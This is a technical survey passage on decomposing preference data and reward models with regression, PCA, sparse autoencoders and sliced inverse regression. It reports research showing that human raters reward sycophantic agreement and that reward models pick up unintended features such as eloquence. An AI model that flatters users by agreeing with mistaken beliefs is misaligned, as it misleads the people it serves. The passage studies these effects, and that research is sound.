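When two attributes are closely correlated, their combined effect is much easier to estimate than the split between them. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference between the two coefficients is more than four times that of their sum, so reporting the sum is a sensible option. Dropping one attribute also gives a narrow interval, but the remaining attribute's coefficient then includes some of the dropped attribute's effect.

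*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models choose between items such as names and numbers, compares each feature's regression coefficient with how often items with that feature win. The coefficients were sometimes larger and sometimes smaller. A raw win rate includes the effects of everything that accompanies the feature, while a regression can move weight from one feature to a correlated one that predicts better. Reporting both is useful because a big gap between them shows that the result depends heavily on the other features in the regression.

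When accuracy is omitted, as in the second row of the table, politeness gets credit for it in proportion to the correlation between the two. Nobody can prove that a list of attributes is complete, but some researchers have tried to measure how much theirs leaves out. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), 50 people looked at pairs of chatbot responses, were told which one other people had preferred, and picked reasons for the preference from 21 categories. They chose "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time, and the paper concludes from this that the categories cover over 90% of human preferences. That estimate seems too high, because the raters were guessing at other people's reasons, and someone given 21 plausible reasons will usually find one that fits.

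In the third row, the accuracy ratings contain random errors with half the variance of accuracy itself. These errors lower the estimated effect of accuracy, and part of that effect is included in the estimate for politeness, because politeness carries information about true accuracy that the ratings lack. A larger sample doesn't correct this. With a million pairs, the analyst would still get 0.56 and 0.26, with very narrow intervals.

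### What people reward in chatbot responses

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used this kind of regression to test whether people prefer sycophantic responses, which seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They scored each comparison as +1 or −1, or 0 for a tie, then used Bayesian logistic regression to predict the human choices from these scores.

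No feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points with the others held equal. Authoritativeness and agreement with the user's beliefs were among the most predictive features, and authoritativeness came first in some versions of the analysis. Truthful responses also had an advantage. These estimates are probably slightly too small, because the regression used a prior that pulls every coefficient towards zero. A rough calculation suggests that the prior reduces a feature's estimated effect by a little over one percentage point if half the pairs differ on that feature.

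The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, compared with roughly 72% for a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. With 1,000 held-out pairs, the margin of error is nearly 3 points either way, so the two may well be equally accurate. This is impressive for a model with two dozen parameters, but it doesn't show that people add up features, just as predicting a clinician's judgements accurately doesn't show how the clinician thinks. Some of the features, such as whether a response is relevant or well written, are also close to judgements of overall quality.

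Sharma and colleagues handled correlated features carefully. Their regression could not reliably separate agreement with beliefs the user states from agreement with beliefs the user implies, so they reported the combined effect of the two features. They also refitted the model on six subsets of the data, and again with individual features left out. The effects changed somewhat, but the overall pattern stayed the same. Leaving out a known feature gives some idea of how an unknown one might affect the results, although an unknown feature could matter more than any on the list.

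They argue, less convincingly, that GPT-4's labeling errors are not a significant problem because the dataset is large. The table above shows that a larger dataset doesn't help with such errors. Their similar results with labels from Claude 2 are more reassuring, although the two models may make the same mistakes.

A newer analysis suggests that a single coefficient for agreement hides too much. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. They used a language model to grade how far each response validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. They did this for three sets of human choices: hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena (a website where users vote between two anonymous models' answers) and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The table gives how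 often the preferred response was more agreeable, minus how often it was less agreeable:

| | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Excluding the many ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and just over 52% in Community Alignment. These win rates don't adjust for other attributes, so some of the advantage may come from qualities that accompany agreement.

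Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Their figures support this for hh-rlhf, but in Chatbot Arena the gap is larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. It is safer to conclude that the effect of agreement depends on the claim and on who is choosing. A linear model can represent this if it includes the product of agreement and validity as an extra attribute. Without it, the coefficient for agreement is an average over whichever claims the dataset contains.

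### Comparing people with language models as judges

Developers often use language models instead of people to choose between responses, and fitting the same regression to both kinds of judge shows where their priorities differ. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) estimated how much each feature changes a response's win rate with the other features held constant. The effect of fulfilling a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing was about four percentage points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for people, while other language models were closer to the human figure.

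*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) made a similar comparison using factors such as fluency and length. Language models' priorities were closer to people's when the models judged text than when they wrote it. The attributes a model rewards as a judge may therefore not be the ones it favours in its own writing.

### Style control on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena uses votes to rank chatbots, and its standard ranking is itself a logistic regression. As LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site, explains, each vote becomes a row with two nonzero entries, one for each chatbot, and the fitted coefficients are the chatbots' strengths. Style control adds differences in style to the same regression:

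P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ'(style_A − style_B)),

where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two chatbots and γ holds the effects of style. Arena, as the site is now called, reported in August 2024 that the ranking changed once it controlled for length and markdown formatting. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later extension, the style features also include the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment from very negative to very positive. Scale AI's leaderboard also uses style control, which Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes.

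Because the regression fits a separate strength for each chatbot, γ mostly reflects variation within matchups, such as whether chatbot A beats chatbot B more often when A's answer is longer. This controls for differences in average quality between chatbots, but not for differences in quality among one chatbot's answers. A chatbot may write more when it has more to say, in which case γ includes some of the value of the content. Arena acknowledges a similar limit for sentiment, since positive answers may also be better answers. To estimate the effect of length itself, researchers need comparisons that change length but keep the content fixed, which a later section covers.

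### A reward model's response to intended and unintended features

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) applied linear regression to the scores of an open-source OpenAssistant reward model with 435 million parameters. They also had an earlier version of the model that had not been trained on the hh-rlhf dataset. GPT-4 Turbo labelled both responses in all 160,800 pairs of that dataset for 19 yes-or-no features. Two were "target" features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which developers wanted the model to reward. The other 17 were "spoiler" features that it might learn by accident, such as eloquence and positive sentiment.

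Revel and colleagues included a separate constant for each pair of responses in the regression to remove the effect of the prompt. This is equivalent to regressing the difference in the two responses' scores on the differences in their labels. They dropped any feature with a variance inflation factor above 5 and corrected their significance tests for the number of features.

Training on hh-rlhf moved the model in the intended direction. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, so the earlier version had given slightly higher scores to harmful text. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, which is still a sizeable effect. The trained model's scores range from −8.5 to 6.2, and under the Bradley–Terry model a gap of 2.09 corresponds to choosing the harmless response 89% of the time.

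Revel and colleagues then checked how often the reward model's ranking agreed with the human choice. Agreement rose from 57% of pairs before training on the dataset to 74% after it. The trained model still disagreed with people on 26% of the pairs, even though it had seen these choices in training. On 8% of all pairs, the model agreed with the human choice before training but not after.

Some of these disagreements may not be errors by the reward model. GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness favoured neither response in 73% of pairs, so many of the human choices may have been close to arbitrary. When the labels did favour one response, they matched the human choice in 86% of pairs where both versions of the reward model also matched it, but in only 34% of pairs where neither version did. In the pairs where neither version matched and the labels also differed from the human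 choice, either people chose carelessly or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model make the same errors about what people wanted. A disagreement rate of 26% is also not obviously high, given how often the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reversed their own choices.

The ties also affect the regression, because a pair in which both responses have the same label provides no direct evidence about that feature. The coefficient for harmlessness therefore comes from at most about 43,000 of the 160,800 pairs. Revel and colleagues also found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them. A feature with unreliable labels will tend to get too small a coefficient even if the reward model responds to it strongly, which can distort comparisons between features.

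### Hand-chosen features in robotics

Robotics researchers use the same linear form to learn a reward from people's choices between two trajectories (recorded or simulated robot movements). The reward of a trajectory is w'Φ, where Φ contains a few hand-coded features, each summed over time, and w contains the person's weights on them.

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a simulated car. The four features were staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. They are not linear in the car's position and speed. The speed feature, for example, is −(v − 1)², where v is the car's speed, so the reward falls if the car goes too fast or too slow. Like replacing x₂ with x₂² in the running example, this works only if the designer has guessed the right curve.

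To relax that assumption, Katz and colleagues added a fifth feature, computed by a small neural network from the car's lateral position, heading and speed and its distance from another car. Each of 15 drivers answered 100 questions, 70 for training the network and 30 for choosing among training runs. On 75 further questions, the extra feature improved prediction for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-coded features already predicted best. The smallest gains amount to one or two answers out of 75 and could easily be chance, but the largest are unlikely to be. A second learned feature added little.

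This result does not show that the designers had overlooked an attribute, because the network received much the same quantities that the hand-coded features used and could improve prediction by transforming or combining them differently. Learning a feature removes the need to choose its formula, but someone still has to supply the right inputs. For one driver, the learned feature peaked sharply when the car pointed straight ahead and fell near the other car. It treated positions in front of and behind the other car alike because its only information about the other car was a distance. When Katz and colleagues added an input that indicated whether the cars were drawing apart, they found that this driver preferred to be in front.

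The extra feature also made the result harder to interpret. With hand-coded features alone, the reward can be read directly from four weights. Katz and colleagues had to plot the learned feature one slice at a time, and the feature mixed heading, speed and collision avoidance differently for different drivers.

### Asking people which features mattered

Another way to separate attributes is to ask people why they chose as they did. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, assume a linear reward and treat any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. Suppose someone prefers an item with features (0, 1) to one with features (10, 2) and says the first feature decided it. The method then swaps the values of the second feature and adds an artificial comparison, in which the person prefers (0, 2) to (10, 1). The second feature differs by −1 in the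 original pair and +1 in the new one, so the two comparisons together provide no evidence that it matters, while both support a preference for a low value of the first.

Peng and colleagues tested this on imaginary mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell. The method needed fewer comparisons to learn accurate rewards than learning from ordinary choices did, and the advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered. A study with 36 people gave similar results, but the participants were applying a reward function the researchers gave them, so they knew which features counted. People judging real responses may not know what influences them. For example, a rater who prefers confident answers is unlikely to list confidence as a reason.

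Wojtowicz and colleagues tested people's own preferences by having 450 participants judge moral dilemmas and 449 choose films. A language model proposed ten named dimensions for each domain, such as privacy or emotional depth. A preference model restricted to these dimensions predicted new choices better than one restricted to random directions. After each choice, some participants saw what the model had inferred about their reasons and could correct it. These corrections could improve prediction further, which suggests people have some useful knowledge of their own reasons.

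## Finding unnamed features in pairs of responses

A regression on named attributes can't detect an attribute that nobody thought to list. To find such attributes, an analyst can turn each response into a vector (an embedding or a hidden state), subtract one response's vector from the other's, and look for patterns in these differences across thousands of pairs. The analyst then has to work out what each pattern means and whether it is related to people's choices.

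### Principal components of response differences

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most, in order, each at right angles to the ones before it. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) use PCA to build Decomposed Reward Models. They ran about 550,000 compared pairs of responses through a network, recorded a hidden state for each response, and subtracted the rejected response's state from the preferred one's. The principal components of these differences are directions w₁, w₂, …, as many as the hidden state has coordinates. Each serves as a small reward model that gives a response with hidden state h the score wᵢ'h. PCA doesn't determine a component's sign, so people could prefer responses at either end of it.

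Luo and colleagues tested the top 100 components on pairs labelled for qualities such as humour. With a reward model built on Gemma-2B, the tenth component picked the more humorous response 96% of the time, compared with 69% for a single head trained the usual way. They chose the best of the 100 components using the same pairs on which they report its accuracy, and some qualities had only a little over 80 pairs. This selection inflates the figures but can't explain most of them, because the best of 100 heads guessing at random would get about 64% on a set that small.

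A fairer test gives each method a few labelled pairs for a quality, 5 on RPR (the benchmark that includes humour) and 15 on RewardBench. It uses these pairs to weight 100 directions, then measures accuracy on other pairs.

| Accuracy (%) | Gemma-2B, RPR | Llama-3-8B, RPR | Gemma-2B, RewardBench | Llama-3-8B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trained head | 71.4 | 84.4 | 73.3 | 87.1 |
| Random directions, better of two kinds | 84.8 | 87.5 | 78.7 | 86.8 |
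| Principal components | 90.0 | 93.1 | 81.4 | 88.5 |

For the smaller model, random directions provide about 70% of the improvement over the single head, so most of that improvement comes from having labelled examples of the quality in question, which the single head did not get. But on RPR, the components beat random directions by more than 5 points with both models.

### Large variance and large influence

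PCA ranks directions without regard to the reward, as noted earlier, so the leading ones need not be those that people care about.

Luo and colleagues offer an argument for why large variance and large influence might coincide. Let z be the preferred response's hidden state minus the rejected one's. A linear head w is trained to maximise the average of log σ(w'z), minus a penalty λ‖w‖². If w'z is small and the differences average to zero, they approximate the gradient of this objective as

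cΣw − 2λw,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of z and c is a constant. Setting the gradient to zero gives Σw = (2λ/c)w, which would make w a principal component. They describe the relationship as approximate, since PCA does not optimise a ranking.

The argument seems to fail for the more basic reason that c is negative. Near zero, 1 − σ(t) is about 1/2 − t/4, so c is −1/4 and the equation becomes Σw = −8λw. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is w = 0. If we instead force w to have length 1, the approximate objective is highest along the direction of least variance.

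The trouble starts with the assumption that the differences average to zero. The average gap between preferred and rejected responses is the main evidence a linear model has about what people like, and centring the data removes it. If we keep this average, m, the same approximation gives

w = 2(S + 8λI)⁻¹m, where S is the average of zz'.

This solution shrinks the average gap most along the directions where responses vary most. Preference learning therefore gives less weight to the directions that PCA ranks first.

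PCA also makes almost no use of the preference labels. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses turns z into −z, which leaves zz' unchanged, so PCA without centring would return the same components even if every label were random. If the analyst centres the data first, the labels affect the components only through the mean that is subtracted.

In the running example, r = x₁ − x₂², each coordinate of the difference between two responses has variance 2, so PCA without centring ranks all ten directions equally. The preferred response is more accurate by about 0.6 on average, and subtracting this mean difference lowers the variance along accuracy to about 1.65. Centred PCA would therefore rank accuracy last, and length would tie with the eight features that have no effect.

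One likely reason the components did well in practice is that the two networks in the table were already reward models, whose training had spread their hidden states apart along the direction that determines the score. With the Gemma model, the first component got 73.5% on RewardBench and the trained head got 73.3%, as we would expect if the component were close to the model's own reward direction. Measuring the angle between the two would settle whether it is. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Luo and colleagues also tried an ordinary chat model, Gemma-2-9B-it, and its components reached 79.6% on RPR after weighting, compared with 74.6% for a trained head and 63.0% for random directions. Directions of large variance can evidently be useful in networks like this one too, although the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

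### Why sparse features are easier to name

Principal components are also hard to interpret, because each must be at right angles to all the others. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset differ only in formatting and half only in tone, by similar amounts, and their directions are 60 degrees apart. The first principal component then lies halfway between the two directions and the second is perpendicular to the first, so both mix formatting with tone. A dictionary with one entry for formatting and one for tone would describe each pair with a single number.

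A sparse autoencoder is trained to learn such a dictionary. Its encoder multiplies the input vector by a matrix, keeps the few largest results and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of dictionary directions, using the results the encoder kept as weights. Training adjusts both parts to make the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original.

This works only if the data are sparse, meaning that each pair differs in a few ways out of many. The pairs in the running example instead differ in all ten features at once, by independent normal amounts, and the differences are distributed the same way in every direction. No method that uses only the differences could pick out the accuracy axis from such data. An autoencoder also shares some of PCA's bias towards large differences, because these contribute most to the reconstruction error. A small dictionary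 may therefore omit a subtle feature that strongly affects choices.

### Describing a preference dataset in words

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, use a sparse autoencoder to explain a dataset of choices. Their method, WIMHF, needs no reward model. It works as follows:

1. Convert each response, without its prompt, into 1,536 numbers using an embedding model from OpenAI. Subtract response B's numbers from response A's, with the order of the two responses shuffled.
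2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has 32 features, of which about 4 are active for a typical pair. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value that B does.
3. Show a language model five pairs from the top 5% of a feature's values and ask what distinguishes the two responses. Repeat this to get five candidate descriptions.
4. Have another language model apply each description to 300 held-out pairs, marking whether it fits A better, B better or neither. Keep the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values, and drop the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant.
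5. Fit a logistic regression of people's choices on one feature at a time, controlling for the difference in word count.

Movva and colleagues also ran steps 3 and 4 on principal components and on the embedding coordinates with the highest variance. Averaged over seven datasets, 19.6 of the 32 sparse features got a description that passed, compared with 12.7 of the embedding coordinates and only 4.9 of the principal components. About 18 of the sparse features were also distinct from one another, or 56% of the dictionary. (A separate analysis in their appendix puts this share at 39%, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

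The first four steps don't use people's choices. They find what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways the two responses in a pair differ often enough that we can learn something about them from the dataset. The last step finds expressed preferences, the features that predict which response people chose.

Two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, show how much the preferences a dataset can measure depend on how its responses were generated. Participants in both started conversations about values, following the same instruction. PRISM's responses come from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, and these differ in content, such as whether they suggest luxury or budget options. A researcher could run steps 1 to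 4 on a sample of responses before paying anyone to compare them.

### What the seven datasets reward

The other five datasets are Chatbot Arena, hh-rlhf, PKU-SafeRLHF, the mixture used to train the Tulu 3 models, and a collection of Reddit comments in which upvotes stand in for choices. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Their results therefore concern taste and values more than accuracy. Some of the larger effects were:

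| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| hh-rlhf | goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | won't express opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 |

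Each figure is a response's win rate when it has more of the feature than the other response, minus its win rate when it has less. A change of −31 points thus means that the refusing response wins just over a third of the time.

The results for refusals conflict. Raters in hh-rlhf preferred responses that avoided unethical requests, while Arena's users voted against refusals, many of which Movva and colleagues found were correct responses to toxic requests. Developers often train reward models on a mixture of such datasets, so the training data can contain conflicting preferences about refusals.

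The examples suggest that Community Alignment's raters disfavoured responses that mentioned sustainability because the prompts had nothing to do with it. The coefficient for sustainability is correct, but it could be misread as a dislike of environmentalism, which seems unlikely given that about 75% of the raters describe themselves as politically centre or left. A reward model trained on these data might still learn to penalise the topic where it is relevant.

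Step 5 works with choices from any source, including language models acting as judges. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* also looks for concepts automatically instead of starting from a fixed list of suspected biases. It found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured fulfilling sensitive requests less than people did.

### How much of the signal the features explain

Movva and colleagues compared predictions from the 32 features with those of a reward model they fine-tuned on the same data. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is the probability that, given a random pair that A won and a random pair that B won, a model predicts a higher chance of A winning for the first pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

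| Dataset | 32 sparse features | Full embedding difference | Reward model | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| hh-rlhf | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share over these five datasets is 67%. That is a lot for 32 numbers per pair, most of them zero, but the share varies widely between datasets. On hh-rlhf the features miss most of what a reward model can learn, so a list of that dataset's significant features should not be read as an account of what its raters wanted.

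About two thirds of the average shortfall comes from replacing the reward model with a linear model on the full embedding. This happens before the sparse step, so a better autoencoder couldn't recover that part. The reward model's performance is also only an estimate of how much is predictable, although a larger reward model did no better on Community Alignment.

### Asking a language model for written principles

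Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis et al., 2025) works from the text of the responses instead of vectors, so it can pick up features that an embedding leaves out. As Movva and colleagues describe it, a language model reads individual pairs along with the choices and proposes principles that might explain those choices. The method then clusters the proposals and uses a language model to check which response fits each principle better, producing a short ranked list. Because it needs the choices from the start, an analyst can't use it to learn what a dataset is able to measure.

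Movva and colleagues took the top ten features from WIMHF and the top ten from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets, then regressed choices on them. Of the 50 features per method, 43 from WIMHF were significant, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. With both sets in one regression, the counts were 34 and 21, though on PKU-SafeRLHF Inverse Constitutional AI had more significant features, 8 to 4. Its written principles were also more general, such as answering the question directly and with specifics, and did not capture the Arena users' preferences for unsafe answers and for Markdown.

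This comparison probably favours WIMHF somewhat, because its features enter the regression as exact numbers from the autoencoder, while a language model has to judge whether each written principle applies. A significant coefficient for a sparse feature shows that the feature's value predicts choices, but not that its description would predict them equally well. Written principles are tested only through their wording. Since both methods contributed significant features to the joint regression, running both seems sensible.

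### Sparse features inside reward models

An embedding model contains no information about a particular reward model. To learn what a reward model computes, researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to its hidden states.

Zhang and colleagues build a reward model, SARM, around an autoencoder. They first train the autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using ordinary web text. They then discard the layers above the middle one, freeze the encoder, and attach a linear head that reads the sparse features. Finally, they train the head and the remaining lower layers on about 80,000 preference pairs. The score is the sum of the active features, each multiplied by its weight, so one can see exactly how much each feature contributed.

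This transparency does not appear to reduce accuracy. The largest version, which keeps the lower half of an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 73.6 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, compared with 71.8 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the result to 68.4. But each reward is a sum over 192 active features out of about 65,000, which makes for a long explanation. Training on preferences also changes the layers that feed the frozen encoder, so the features may describe the hidden states less cleanly than before.

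Zhang and colleagues also increased the weight of one safety-related feature. Scores rose for safe answers to dangerous questions but barely changed elsewhere. Changing a weight only affects responses for which the feature is active, so the result confirms that the feature is active mostly on safe answers. Any feature with that pattern of activity would give the same result, whatever its name.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also builds a new reward model, but a much smaller one. It leaves a chat model unchanged and uses autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on models from the same family. It selects 128 features that are active more often on preferred responses and 128 that are active more often on rejected ones. Each feature has a direction in the decoder, and a small neural network with one hidden layer computes the score from the hidden state's inner products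 with these 256 directions. About 1,000 labelled pairs are enough to train it.

| Accuracy (%) by input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| The selected features' own activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

The selected directions predict almost as well as the whole hidden state, but random directions come within 3 points of them. Information about which response is safer or more truthful seems to be spread so widely through the hidden state that a few hundred directions of almost any kind will contain most of it. A small set of directions can therefore predict well without being the relevant ones. Liu and colleagues argue that their directions generalise better to text from a model in training. Chat models trained with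 the help of SparseRM did score higher than those trained with the whole hidden state, but only by 0.3 to 1.2 points.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, set out to explain an existing reward model. They trained two ordinary reward models on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model's hidden states. For each feature they compute

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

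where h⁺ and h⁻ are the feature's total activation on preferred and rejected responses, and C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. The constant keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. A feature with totals of 300 and 100, when C is 100, gets 0.4. With totals of 3 and 1, it gets only about 0.02. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top-ranked features were to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 that got the highest rating.

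| | Works on | Explains or builds | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposed Reward Models, Luo and colleagues | differences of hidden states | builds new reward heads | weighted sum |
| WIMHF, Movva and colleagues | differences of embeddings | explains a set of choices | logistic regression |
| SARM, Zhang and colleagues | hidden states, middle layer | builds a new reward model | linear head |
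| SparseRM, Liu and colleagues | hidden states of a chat model | builds a new reward model | small nonlinear network |
| SAFER, Shi and colleagues | hidden states of a reward model | explains an existing reward model | ranking of features |

### Testing features by altering the training data

Shi and colleagues tested their 32 features by using them to decide which training labels to corrupt. They scored each pair by how much more its preferred response activated the safe features, and its rejected response the unsafe ones. They then reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained a new reward model from scratch on the altered data. The results for the 1-billion-parameter model, with 5% of labels reversed, were:

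| Pairs with reversed labels | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random pairs | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Pairs selected by reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Pairs selected by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Selecting pairs by their features damaged safety the most and left general chat ability intact, so the features identify the pairs that teach safety. Using the features to improve the data worked less well, as removing the lowest-scoring pairs raised the safety score by less than two points at best.

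Movva and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the other direction. They reversed the labels of the 1,000 Arena pairs in which the feature for refusing was most strongly active, so that the refusal became the preferred response. A reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. Training on the reversed labels raised the score to 46.2% without harming the model's other abilities.

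These results are among the most convincing because they don't rely on anyone's interpretation of a description. But they test whether a feature identifies influential training pairs, not whether a given reward model's score depends on the feature. SAFER ranks features by the dataset's labels and never uses the score of the model it is meant to explain. A feature chosen this way may have no effect on the score, just as a property that a probe can decode may have none. A more direct test would be to remove the feature from the hidden state and measure how much the score changes.

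### Are the descriptions faithful?

A description can sound right and still fit a feature badly. WIMHF guards against this by checking descriptions on held-out pairs, but the check is easy to pass. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a description passes with a correlation of about 0.18, which accounts for only 3% of the feature's variance. The average correlation was 0.33, or 11% of the variance. Even a perfect description would fall short of a correlation of 1, because the language model marks only which response fits better, not by how much. But if a feature's values were normally distributed, perfect marks would still have a correlation of 0.8 with them.

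A second check uses notes that some Community Alignment raters wrote to explain why they preferred a response. WIMHF never sees these notes. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 notes matched at least one of the four features most active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The feature descriptions therefore contain information about raters' reasons, although many of the matches would have occurred with random inactive features too.

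Movva and colleagues also asked three machine learning researchers to review the 47 features that predicted choices best, and the majority found all 47 clear and 41 helpful. But reviewers can find a feature's description clear without knowing whether it fits the feature. In SARM, for example, GPT-4o described one feature as concerning ethical considerations, but one of the three passages that Zhang and colleagues print for it is a stock line inviting the user to ask more questions. A description is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. Movva and colleagues similarly advise practitioners to read pairs across the whole range of a feature's values.

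### Do the same features come back after retraining?

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so two training runs can produce different dictionaries that reconstruct the data about equally well. If a feature appears in only one run, it is hard to argue that raters respond to it in particular.

Movva and colleagues retrained their autoencoder on hh-rlhf with a different random seed and matched each feature to the one in the other run with the most similar description. They report that features generally had a close counterpart, and they got similar results with another embedding model. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because they print only a handful of matched pairs for each test and give no match rate. The matching always finds a counterpart, and many features of hh-rlhf concern refusing, deflecting or asking questions, so even unrelated features could look alike. In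 one of the printed matches, a feature for questioning the user's motives is paired with one for expressing confusion or asking questions instead of addressing the request. It would be more informative to compare the two features' values on the same pairs of responses, and to report how many features have a counterpart that correlates above some threshold.

The analyst also chooses the size of the dictionary. On Community Alignment, a dictionary of 32 features yielded 24 distinct ones, and a dictionary of 128 yielded 72. Across the seven datasets, larger dictionaries did not predict choices better. The number of features is therefore not an estimate of the number of relevant directions. A larger dictionary may split a broad feature such as "refuses" into refusals of violence, insults and so on.

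Instability in individual features matters less if the goal is only to find the relevant subspace. Two dictionaries may represent the same subspace along different axes, and would then make the same predictions from different features. Comparing the subspaces spanned by the predictive features would distinguish this case from a real failure to replicate.

### What subtraction and a linear final step miss

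Even if an autoencoder found a feature for the difference in length in the running example, WIMHF's regression would give it a coefficient of zero, just as the linear regression on named attributes did.

A more flexible model than the regression would help little, because the subtraction removes information about how far each response is from the ideal length. Such a model could learn that accuracy predicts choices less well when the lengths are far apart, but it could not identify which response had the better length.

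When Movva and colleagues gave their regression both embeddings instead of the difference, it predicted choices less well. A linear regression can't represent curved effects with either input, so this result doesn't rule them out. Testing for them would require adding squares or products, or fitting a nonlinear model to the two embeddings.

There is some evidence that effects depend on the prompt. Adding products of prompt and response features to a regression on the embeddings raised the AUC on hh-rlhf from 0.647 to 0.674, though the average gain over the datasets was only about 0.01. A linear step without such products gives each feature the same weight for every prompt, which is why off-topic remarks about sustainability produced an apparent dislike of sustainability.

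Methods that encode each response separately have an advantage here. An autoencoder like SARM's could learn one feature that is active only when a response is much too long and another only when it is much too short. A linear head could give both features a negative weight, and the score would then fall on either side of the ideal length, roughly as −x₂² does. The autoencoder first learns its features by reconstructing hidden states, without data on choices, so whether it learns such a pair depends on whether the pair helps with reconstruction.

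## Recovering directions from choices by inverse regression

The regressions described so far predict a score or a choice from a response's features. Inverse regression reverses this by grouping responses by score or choice and examining how the features differ between groups. The analyst doesn't have to guess the shape of the reward function. The method needs only inputs and outputs, so it also works for human raters, for whom we can't compute gradients.

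### Slice means and slice covariances

Li (1991), in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, introduced the best-known version, sliced inverse regression (SIR). It has five steps:

1. Standardise the features so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated. If Σ is their covariance matrix, this means subtracting the mean and multiplying by Σ^(−1/2).
2. Sort the responses by score and cut the list into slices of about equal size.
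3. Average the features within each slice, which gives one mean vector m_h per slice.
4. Compute M = Σ_h p_h m_h m_h', where p_h is the share of responses in slice h.
5. Take the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, and multiply them by Σ^(−1/2) to return to the original units.

The slices depend only on the order of the scores, so stretching or compressing the reward scale doesn't change them. In a simulation with 400 observations, Li reduced ten inputs to two directions, and a plot of the output against these estimated directions looked very similar to a plot against the true directions.

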